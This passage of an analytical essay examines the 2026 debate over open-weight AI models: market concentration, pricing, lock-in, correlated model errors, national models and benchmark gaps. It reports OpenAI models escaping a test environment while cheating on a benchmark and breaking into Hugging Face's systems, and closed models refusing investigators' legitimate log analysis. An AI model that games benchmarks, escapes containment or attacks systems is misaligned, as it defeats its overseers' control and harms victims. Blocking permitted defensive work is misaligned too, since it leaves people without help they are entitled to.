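In August the argument widened from Chinese models to Anthropic's ambitions. On *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker repeated a remark attributed to Amodei, that Anthropic could one day be the last private company left anywhere. Baker had heard it second-hand, from several people he said he trusted, and took it as a sign that Anthropic wanted itself and the government to decide who could use the most powerful AI. Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called the story "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks noted that Amodei had not denied it himself.

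Amodei answered the broader charge on X. He called it a "false choice" that society must either concentrate AI through regulation or distribute it widely. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, just as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do. He wrote that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. His examples were the exemptions in California's bills and a testing plan with stricter tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones. He overstated the exemption in one of those bills, SB 53, when he said it was complete for firms with less than $500 million in revenue. Such a firm still has some reporting duties if it trains a frontier model.

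The Information's report is harder to reconcile with his account. If Anthropic lobbied for reviews of models from Meta and SpaceX, it was trying to extend a burden to companies that were behind it. Both companies are large, and a model can be dangerous without being the best. Still, a company that wanted to help others catch up would have left them out of the reviews.

Sacks replied that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers and are known for long queues, and that models would wait for approval while China ignored the same limits. He wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies thought it "too powerful to centralize". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules.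 Kahn conceded that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison favours regulation, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and a city that loses a few restaurants still has thousands.

Amodei also argued that AI concentrates power with or without regulation, because the best models need so much computing power. He thought open weights help only a little, since they shift power towards whoever owns the most chips. K3 is some evidence against him, because Moonshot came within months of the leaders with far less money and computing power. The strength of that evidence depends on how much Moonshot learned from the leaders' models, and on whether it can stay as close now that copying them is harder.

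## The argument that a country needs many models

On 24 July 2026, while officials in Washington were weighing a ban on Chinese models, Nvidia published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter from 25 companies and organisations. The signatories argue that American leadership depends less on any one frontier model than on a strong model ecosystem, meaning all the models, developers, hosts and tools that a country's users can choose from. They ask policymakers to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The letter does not mention China, although the strongest open-weight model at the time was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

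The letter claims that open weights lower prices, free customers from dependence on one supplier, remove single points of failure, let outsiders find flaws, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. It cites no studies for these claims, and some have much better evidence than others.

### Who signed, and what they gain

The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, a16z, Y Combinator and Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing, and that each would gain if the US government blocked Chinese developers such as Moonshot. OpenAI and Google then signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). A later version on Microsoft's website lists about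 270 names, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

In a Fortune column, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) accepted that some of the concern was probably genuine but found a business interest behind every position. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models. Its big customers OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend on it less, partly by building their own chips, so companies that run open models could one day replace them as Nvidia's main buyers. Replit, which builds software tools on other developers' models, wants models that are cheaper and easier to adapt. OpenAI sells closed models, but it had just had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6, and it may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer.

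The signatories ask the government to act, but signing also did not commit any of them to publishing a model, so Google and OpenAI could sign the letter and keep their best models closed. The signatories' motives deserve as much suspicion as those of the labs that ask for restrictions, but motives do not settle whether either group's claims are true.

### Lower prices, and who pays for the training

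When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with suitable computers can sell access to it, and buyers can compare sellers of an identical product. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied sales through the marketplace OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. The number of companies hosting models rose from 27 to 90 during 2025, and some open models had more than 20 hosts. Open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft or Amazon, both of which signed the letter.

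Independent price records also show that open models change price more often. The website overfeed.news recorded the listed prices of 421 paid models on OpenRouter every day for 90 days, up to 19 November 2026. Its *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) counted 732 changes, 97% of them on open-weight models. Only 6% of the closed models changed price.

It is harder to show that open models force closed labs to charge less. The analyst Nick Patience argues in *Patience on AI* (2026) that open models can set prices without winning market share. That is plausible, but most closed models kept their listed prices during those 90 days. A lab may instead respond by offering a better model at the same price. Demirer and colleagues found that the cost of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold, while the average price customers paid per token hardly changed, because they kept moving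 to better models.

A falling average price can also mislead, because the average can fall without any seller cutting prices. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens passing through a service run by Vercel, a software company that signed the letter. This was their first majority there, and the average price per token fell by 23.2%. Suppose open models cost $1 and closed ones $6, and the open share rises from 45% to 56%. The average then falls from $3.75 to $3.20, or by about 15%, because customers save money by switching to open models.

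Many customers have been slow to switch to open models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports that closed models handled 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter and earned more than 95% of the revenue, at six times the price of open ones. Some users paid more for closed models that scored worse than an open alternative. Nagle and Yue estimated that moving those users to the better and cheaper models would have saved $24.8 billion across the market in 2025, extrapolating from a sample of just under 1% of it. Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, another signatory. Test scores also omit much that customers care about. Lambert writes on Interconnects that many businesses want to switch but find today's open models too weak on tasks unlike those the models were trained for.

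Low prices also make it unclear who will pay for the next model. Competition among hosts pushes the price of an open model towards the cost of running it, leaving little to pay for training. Someone has to fund training for another reason, such as selling chips or weakening a competitor. In October 2026 Meta released a closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published the weights of a different model, Muse Spark Open. Patience notes that Meta makes no money directly from either. If Meta stopped publishing weights, users could keep the ones they had but would need another source of improvements.

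### Whether customers can leave

The letter says that open weights assure customers they will not become locked into a single provider. Closed providers can withdraw access to their models, as Anthropic did in mid-2025 when it cut off the coding startup Windsurf from Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) call this a kill switch used against a competitor, since Anthropic sells its own coding tool. They also report that nine in ten startups in Y Combinator's summer 2025 group were built around AI, and that nearly all of those relied on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. No supplier could cut off a startup's model in this way if the startup ran downloaded weights on its own computers.

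But a company can become dependent on an open model too. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, describe how a business that adapts a model learns where it is strong, how it fails and how best to instruct it. That knowledge makes further work on the same model cheaper and a switch to an unfamiliar one more expensive. In their mathematical model, an established developer faces a newcomer in a second period. Leaving out the terms that are the same for both, the business's cost of reaching quality Q is

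cQ² / (1 + kα) if it stays, and cQ² / (1 + η) if it switches

where c scales the cost, α is how much people used its product in the first period, k measures how much that use helps with later work, and η is how open the established developer was. Openness helps the newcomer because it can learn from what the established developer published. If both charge the same, the business stays whenever kα is larger than η. For instance, if kα is 1 and η is 0.5, staying costs half of cQ² and switching costs two-thirds of it.

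An established developer can therefore be open and still keep its customers if they have learned a great deal from using its model. If they have learned only a moderate amount, it does better by restricting openness to hold the newcomer back. Xu and colleagues warn that forcing a dominant developer to be fully open can backfire, because the developer may charge a high fee while it can, and the businesses that use its model then invest less. This objection does not apply to the letter, which asks the government to permit open weights, not to require them.

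Many firms appear to depend on a single model. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of these firms still gave more than 90% of their work to one model. Firms with a second model already connected could switch to it more easily in an emergency, even if they seldom use it.

A usable open-weight model also reduces the incentive for regulatory capture, because a firm gains less from rules that burden its rivals when its customers can switch to the open model. This protection is lost if the rules also apply to the open model.

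Ramzanali and Wheeler propose instead to forbid model providers from discriminating against customers that compete with them, much as American law did with railways and telephone companies. Such a rule would have protected Windsurf without anyone training a new model. But regulators would have to enforce it, and large providers would try to influence how they did so.

### Why the market tends towards few firms

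Economists have reasons to expect concentration even without restrictions. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) predicted that the market for the most capable models would tend towards a natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. The letter, however, asks the government to keep "the frontier plural", as if competition would last unless officials damaged it.

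The main reason is that training a model is expensive and answering one more query is cheap. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each unit of service costs $1. A company that sells a billion units has an average cost of $2, while a newcomer that sells 100 million has an average cost of $11. The newcomer must win a large share of the market before it can match the leader's price, and its investors must cover the losses until then. One model can also serve many industries with minor changes, so a company that has paid for training can enter another industry more cheaply than a specialist can.

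Newcomers also have trouble getting what they need to train a model. Three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), and all three are building AI businesses of their own. Large technology companies hold much of the data that people generate online. Most experienced researchers already work for the leading developers, and a newcomer has to pay them enough to leave. Once a product has many users, their corrections and choices help improve it, which attracts more users.

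Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj reach a similar conclusion in *Old Moats for New Models*, based on the history of earlier technologies. They doubt that patents and secrecy will keep newcomers out for long, because knowledge leaks, but they expect control of scarce resources to. Startups would then mostly build applications on the leaders' models, as they do for smartphones. The paper lists safety and governance procedures among these resources, along with computing power and data. A law that requires such procedures may therefore raise the value of something the incumbents already have, even if the law is a good one.

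Surveys of business customers support the prediction of a concentrated frontier. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, put Anthropic at 40% of business use in 2025, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%, according to Aigazine. In a survey of 100 large companies by a16z, OpenAI had about 56% of spending on models, and executives expected it to have 53% in 2026, with Anthropic and Google at 18% each, The Decoder reported. Each investor ranked a company it had invested in first, Anthropic for Menlo and OpenAI for a16z, but both sets of figures put the three companies' combined share at almost nine-tenths.

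Despite that concentration, no leader has been secure. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and that a leading model usually kept its place for only a few months. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably change models faster than a typical company does. Vipra and Korinek had also expected fierce competition among models somewhat behind the frontier. The number of developers on OpenRouter almost doubled in 2025, from 43 to 85, mostly because new open-model developers joined.

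Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for open models might be a "rogue" technology giant, and had Meta in mind, that gave its models away to hurt its competitors. Meta still publishes weights, but it now keeps its best model closed. Moonshot, a much smaller company, has since come close to the leaders, though how much it owes to distillation is disputed. Lambert expects a few closed labs to form an oligopoly beside a larger and more varied business in open models. The figures so far fit that forecast. If it is right, the top of the market will be concentrated however many models there are below it.

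### Ten products built on one model

The letter warns that a few closed models create "single points of failure". Adding suppliers removes that danger only if they fail at different times and for different reasons.

Suppose ten companies sell tools that check software for security flaws, and each tool misses 10% of the flaws. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten tools miss a given flaw is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Now suppose all ten companies adapted the same open-weight model, and that model cannot recognise 8% of flaws however they adapt it. All ten tools will miss those flaws. A customer that uses all ten tools instead of one reduces its misses from 10% to about 8%, so having ten suppliers gives it little more protection than having one.

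Open weights can make this problem worse, because they make it cheap to build on somebody else's model. BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead* cites Stanford's AI institute for the finding that 63% of newly adapted models start from a Chinese one. It also reports that developers have made more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family, so a weakness in Qwen could turn up in thousands of products with different names.

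Economists call it a monoculture when many decision-makers rely on one system. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared method of scoring people can look like the best choice to each employer or bank and still leave society worse off than independent, less accurate judges would, because everyone using the shared method makes the same mistakes.

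Models from different companies also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong would choose the same answer a third of the time if they guessed at random. Real pairs did so 60% of the time. For two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on a close relative of the other, the figure was 97%. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer almost every time both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

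Having the same developer raised two models' agreement on those questions by only about two percentage points, after the researchers controlled for accuracy. More accurate models agreed with each other more, so a customer who buys only the most accurate models may get less variety than one who also buys less accurate ones.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers judged independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. (Other research they cite suggests that monoculture may help applicants on average, since those who do get offers have more to choose from.)

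These results come from older models, but newer models show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of the answers may have been in the training data. Still, the models came from three competing companies, which probably trained them on much of the same internet text.

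Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better sign that two models are independent than their having different developers. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's, which it can do when the texts share patterns. After correcting for how often each character appeared, they checked whether the pairs that looked most different also made fewer shared mistakes on ten separate tests. Shared errors beyond what chance would produce were 48% lower among the most different fifth of pairs than among the most similar fifth. How close the models' answers were in meaning did not predict shared errors. The study does not prove what causes the association, but a government could use a similar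 method to choose a second model that really differs from the first.

A second supplier protects well against a failure that affects one company, such as an outage, a bankruptcy or an official order. When Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5, its customers could turn to GPT-5.5. But it is a weak safeguard against errors that both models learned from the same material. This matters for safety because developers increasingly use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models because it marked wrong answers as right when it had made the same mistakes.

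### Outside inspection and access for defenders

The letter compares open weights to open-source software, which programmers around the world can read and repair. The comparison is only partly right, because a programmer can read source code and see what it does, but nobody can read the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights in that way. Open weights let outsiders run any test they like, look at what happens inside the model, and repeat each other's experiments without the developer's permission. A closed developer can allow some of this, but it chooses who does it and can stop them.

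Finding a flaw is also easier than removing it from every copy. The maintainers of an open-source program can publish a repair, and users have a reason to install it. A developer can publish a safer version of an open-weight model, but a criminal will keep the old one. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that the security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers advertised them as free of safeguards, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. ThreatDown sells protection against such threats, and a download is not an attack, but the figures show that people remove safeguards and that others want the results.

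Replying to the letter on behalf of Anthropic, Amodei agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He did not accept that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. The letter says only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

The letter's case for defenders had an unusually direct test a few days before the letter came out. In July 2026, an AI system broke into Hugging Face's computers. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a testing environment while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before the company knew this, says that staff trying to reconstruct the attack first gave a log of more than 17,000 events to leading closed models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained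 real attack commands, and could not distinguish investigators from attackers.

Hugging Face then did the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The work took hours rather than the usual days, and neither the attackers' data nor the stolen passwords left the company's systems. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before they need one. It adds that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

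The Hugging Face case is good evidence that some defenders need a model they control. It is weaker evidence on whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall, because it is only one case and Hugging Face has far more expertise than most victims. Closed providers could also fix part of the problem by giving verified defenders a version with fewer safeguards. That would have let Hugging Face continue its investigation, but its data would still have gone to an outside company. Someone would also have to decide who counts as a defender, and a hospital attacked at a weekend may not have time to apply.

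The attack also supports the letter's point that closed models can fail in dangerous ways. Keeping the weights private did not stop OpenAI's models from getting out of their test. But OpenAI could at least change or withdraw those models afterwards.

### The case against more models

The strongest argument for restricting open weights is that nobody can undo a release. By the time someone discovers that an open-weight model helps with attacks, copies may already be on thousands of computers in countries that don't cooperate. The letter acknowledges that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. This is a reason to test models before publication, since a government can lift a mistaken delay a month later but can't reverse a mistaken approval.

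How much a model's release matters depends on whether its abilities help attackers or defenders more. In computer security, defenders have some advantages. They can search their own software for flaws before an attacker does, and a repair can reach millions of machines in days. Amodei fears that biology will be different, because a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defenders would then have to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Operation Warp Speed, the American covid vaccine programme, showed that this takes years even in the best case. Giving everyone the same model would not shorten that work enough to matter.

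The letter does not address this, because it discusses cyberattacks but not biology. Amodei has not shown that any published model can do what he fears, and he presents it as a worry that should be tested. His argument also applies more to particular dangerous abilities than to openness itself. An open model that cannot help make a weapon does not pose this risk, and once an equally capable open model is available, blocking the next one achieves little.

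Having more developers also creates more chances for one of them to make a terrible mistake. If each developer independently has a 1% chance each year of releasing a model that enables a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is about 3% a year with three developers and about 18% with twenty. Independence made the ten security tools safer because a customer needed only one of them to work, but here it increases the risk because one failure is enough. The calculation assumes that the newcomers' models are as powerful as the leaders'. Most are not, but the risk grows as they catch up.

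Competition may also make each developer less careful. Vipra and Korinek note that a company with few rivals can take more account of the harm its models might do. Suppose a month of extra testing costs a lab $100 million in lost sales when it has no close rival, and $500 million when a competitor would take its customers. The testing is equally useful in both cases, but the lab is much more likely to skip it in the second. Open weights could add to the pressure by cutting the profits that pay for safety work.

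Vipra and Korinek warn that widespread reliance on one or a few models creates a risk for the whole economy, and that concentration can encourage regulatory capture. They want regulators to keep the market open to newcomers and to hold the most capable models to safety and quality standards, somewhat as they do with public utilities. A shared minimum standard for testing would make the number of competitors matter less, though that standard can itself be captured.

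A larger number of developers would also make it harder to slow AI development in an emergency. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for international tools to slow development if it starts to advance beyond human control. Governments could watch five companies fairly closely, but they would find it much harder to watch fifty, and could not stop people from continuing to develop weights they had already downloaded. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* described the two camps as having different theories of danger. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg fear a small group of gatekeepers, while Amodei and the petition's signatories fear that powerful abilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them.

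Amodei's objection that open weights mostly shift power to whoever owns the chips also applies here. Few organisations can run a model as large as K3 on their own computers, so most of its users will rent computers from a cloud company. The three big cloud firms would keep much of their influence even if every model were free.

This objection applies much more strongly to training models than to using them. Ninety companies were hosting models by the end of 2025, and Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 itself. Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers. Very few companies could have trained it, but a small law firm could buy the machines to run it. Open weights can therefore give people control over existing models while a few companies still control the development of new ones.

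### Models, owners and countries

People who want "more models" may be worried about quite different things, and the remedy for one worry can do nothing for another.

Reducing the risk that many systems will make the same mistake requires models that behave differently. Having different owners does not guarantee this, as the forecasting test of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini showed. A single owner could in principle produce two such models by training them on different data with different methods, but it would have little commercial reason to. Buyers could check how much models differ by testing them together and counting the errors they share, but they rarely do.

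Guarding against high prices, a sudden cut-off or too much political influence requires models with different owners. A competing supplier's model would serve Windsurf even if it made exactly the same errors as Claude, as long as the supplier would sell to it. Different owners can also contest each other's claims when officials write rules. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta had the money and access to lobby against restrictions on Chinese models. Ten startups that all build on Claude add much less of this variety, because each depends on Anthropic's goodwill. They would be freer if each held a copy of the same open weights, even though their products might all fail together.

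A model's country of origin matters to anyone who fears a foreign government. A British hospital that buys from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has three competing suppliers, but the US government could cut off all three. An American bank that used K3, GLM-5.2 and Qwen would have three suppliers under the Chinese government's authority. Open weights reduce the danger of being cut off, since downloaded copies keep running, but users could still face hidden weaknesses or be left without updates.

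Measures that address one fear can conflict with measures that address another. Hugging Face relied on a Chinese model to investigate the attack after American closed models refused to help, and Fortune (2026) emphasised the model's origin. If Washington had frightened American companies away from such models in the name of security, Hugging Face might have had no suitable tool. An equally good American open-weight model would have avoided the conflict, but Meta published Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American open-weight model so far, only in October, three months after the attack.

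## Attempts to widen the supply of models

The US government supported open-weight models in principle well before the July 2026 dispute. In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, found too little evidence of danger to justify restricting them and recommended monitoring the risks instead. The report's chapter *Competition, Innovation, and Research* predicted that open weights would probably have little effect on the market for the most advanced models, because few organisations have the computing power to train one. NTIA expected open weights to do more for companies that build products on top of models. It also warned that a long list of open models could make the market look more competitive than it was.

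In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration argued that the United States had a strategic reason to lead in open models because they could become global standards in business and research. The plan left developers to decide whether to publish their weights. Most of its practical proposals concerned access to computing power. One was a more permanent form of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme that gives researchers computing time, data and models.

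NAIRR is small by the industry's standards. Its planners asked in January 2023 for $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. NTIA compared this with the more than $7 billion that Meta expected to spend on AI chips in 2024 alone. A programme of that size can help universities study and adapt models but could not pay for a competitor to the leading labs. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) points out that private cloud companies administer NAIRR, so it also depends on the industry it is supposed to balance.

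### Who publishes American open-weight models

Reflection AI is the best-funded attempt to build a new American company around open weights. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two former Google DeepMind researchers founded the company in March 2024 and that its chief executive put its value at $25 billion in April 2026. Reflection then signed computing deals worth $6.3 billion with SpaceX and $1 billion with the cloud company Nebius. The SpaceX deal alone is worth more than twice the budget NAIRR's planners wanted for six years.

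Reflection published the weights of Beam, its first model, on 16 October. Beam has 501 billion parameters, and in Reflection's own tests it scored about as well as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had already replaced in August. According to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026), the company is betting on efficiency, because a model that needs fewer tokens to finish a task can cost less to use than one with a lower price per token.

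Two other startups have published large models. Arcee AI began releasing versions of its 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large in January 2026, and Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, followed with Inkling in July.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, releases more than any of these companies. It publishes the training data and code for its Olmo models as well as the weights, so other researchers can repeat the training or change it. Such disclosure is unusual, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined disclosed its training data in the way the standard definition of open-source AI requires. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to Ai2's work, with Nvidia providing about half.

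Nvidia also trains its own open models, called Nemotron, and invests in Reflection, so much of the American effort depends on one chipmaker. When Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Open-source AI without Jensen* that Huang had been flooding open models with funding that would "very likely dry up". By 2 December Lambert's podcast was listing the episode as "Jensen's blip", so the money may be safer than he feared, although Nvidia's support had depended heavily on one executive's enthusiasm.

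The largest technology companies can publish much stronger models, but they have switched between open and closed releases more than once. OpenAI, which mostly sells closed models, released the open-weight gpt-oss in August 2025. Meta, once the leading American publisher of open weights, kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a family of open models small enough to run on a laptop, and Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of American open-source AI, as Fortune (2026) reported. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October. On 1 December Amazon published Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters and is the strongest American open-weight model so far.

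These releases are roughly what Nathan Lambert wanted when he started the ATOM Project in August 2025 to campaign for more American open models. The campaign's contribution is hard to judge because the companies also had commercial reasons to release the models. Amazon, for example, optimised Ergo for its own chips, which gives customers who like the model a reason to rent computers from Amazon.

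### Open weights with conditions

A published model can still come with restrictions. The licences on gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer let anyone use, change and sell the models, but Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announces "limited commercial terms" that make the model free for many developers but not all. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) explains that companies selling access to Muse Spark Open need a separate agreement with Meta once they pass a $20 million threshold. Moonshot set a similar condition for Kimi K3.

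Such terms help fund training, because the developer can claim a share of what large hosts earn. They also weaken the competition among hosts that keeps prices low, because the developer can charge every large host a fee that they all pass on to customers, or refuse to license a host it regards as a rival. Small users still get most of the benefit, since they can run the model themselves without reaching the threshold.

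Developers can also tighten the terms from one version to the next. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence, but the terms for GLM-5.3 require the very largest companies to go through a security review. A business that built products on the older version can keep using it on the old terms, but may have to accept the new ones to get improvements.

### How far behind open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.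 Fable 5.2 led the index with 368.

The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The lag at release has varied. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Both measures compare public releases, and the labs may have had equally good models privately before then.

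Public tests probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train a model towards a public test, sometimes unintentionally when the questions turn up in their training data.

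The results Amazon (2026) published with Ergo show a similar pattern. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on two public coding tests and two private Amazon task sets.

| Model | DeepSWE (public) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public) | Software engineering (private) | Very long tasks (private) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (US, closed) | 75.2 | 65.2 | 78.7 | 72.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China, open) | 77.9 | 63.3 | 58.6 | 13.1 |
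| Amazon Ergo (US, open) | 74.2 | 46.2 | 65.4 | 20.5 |
| GLM-5.3 (China, open) | 69.5 | 36.9 | 44.3 | 9.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small (US, open) | 67.3 | 12.9 | 51.3 | 6.0 |
| Muse Spark Open (US, open) | 56.6 | 5.1 | 28.1 | 1.2 |
| Beam (US, open) | 42.0 | 4.5 | 26.4 | 0.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (US, open) | 3.7 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matches Fable 5.2 on both public tests but solves less than a fifth as many of Amazon's very long tasks. Amazon ran most of these tests itself, and its private tasks may suit Ergo because they come from Amazon's own businesses. That could explain why Ergo beats K3.1 Pro on them, but not why Ergo loses so badly to Fable 5.2. A company could switch to an open model now for help with ordinary coding, but it would lose a great deal of capability on long projects that an AI system has to do alone.

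The table also shows that open weights have come closer to the frontier than NTIA predicted, but mostly through Chinese developers and one of the world's richest companies. Reflection, the independent American newcomer, is well behind despite its $7.3 billion in computing deals. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and runs one of the three largest cloud services, so Ergo gives customers another model without adding a new owner to the industry.

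### Who uses them

Chinese developers have a much bigger lead in use than in capability. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted downloads of about 1,500 open models from Hugging Face, using the site's own records up to July 2025 and their own daily counts afterwards. Chinese models passed American ones in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion total downloads to the American models' 723 million.

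Downloads are a rough measure of use. A company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it, while an automated testing system may download the same small model again and again. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of all downloads, and Alibaba's Qwen family includes many of the popular ones.

The marketplace OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand figures for tokens processed, which are closer to actual use but cover only the ten most popular open models each month. Chinese models' share of those tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Mozilla found from OpenRouter's public rankings that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. Mozilla and Lambert campaign for open models, but their figures come from a company that also sells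 access to closed models.

There is also demand for American open models. Lambert and Brand set a download target for each model based on typical downloads of models its size, and found that gpt-oss and Nemotron 3 Super had exceeded theirs by a factor of roughly 17 to 20. Forlini reported that Nvidia's Nemotron ranked sixth on OpenRouter in early October, the highest of any American model. Yet Nemotron 3 Ultra solved almost none of the hard coding problems in Amazon's comparison. Many customers presumably want a model for simpler work, so a developer can win them without matching the most capable models.

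Publishing more models may do less for competition than making the existing ones easier to run. In a developer survey that Mozilla commissioned with the research firm SlashData, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Asked about difficulties with open models, 27% named the cost of computing, 26% security or compliance, and 23% complex deployment. Only 17% said the models were not good enough.

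### National models on foreign chips

Other governments want models that the American and Chinese governments cannot withdraw. In September 2025, Switzerland's two federal technical universities and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano, and published the weights, data and training code. Britain has set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that backs domestic companies.

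Apertus protects Switzerland well against the kind of cut-off Anthropic's customers experienced in June. No foreign company can switch it off, and Swiss researchers know how to train a successor. But the Alps supercomputer runs on Nvidia chips. If the United States stopped selling them, the existing machine would keep working, but Switzerland would have trouble expanding it or replacing worn-out parts. Apertus is also less capable than Claude or GPT. An office used to those models could still translate and summarise documents with a 70-billion-parameter model, but could not rely on it for harder work.

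The British money could bring a different kind of independence, because a successful British developer would employ people who understand the technology and would answer to British courts. But £500 million is roughly a tenth of Reflection's deal with SpaceX, so it is more useful for backing specialised companies than for training a frontier model. If those companies rent American cloud services, an American order could still stop their work. Foreign companies could also buy them, as Google bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014.

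A country can reduce these risks without making its own chips. It could store good open-weight models from several countries on computers within its borders and regularly test whether hospitals and ministries can run on them. This would cost far less than training a national model and would cover the most likely emergency, a sudden loss of access. But it would not give the country influence over how future models develop.

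### CSET's plan for a more open market

In a report published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Corrigan argues that supporting new developers will achieve little if a few companies control what those developers need.

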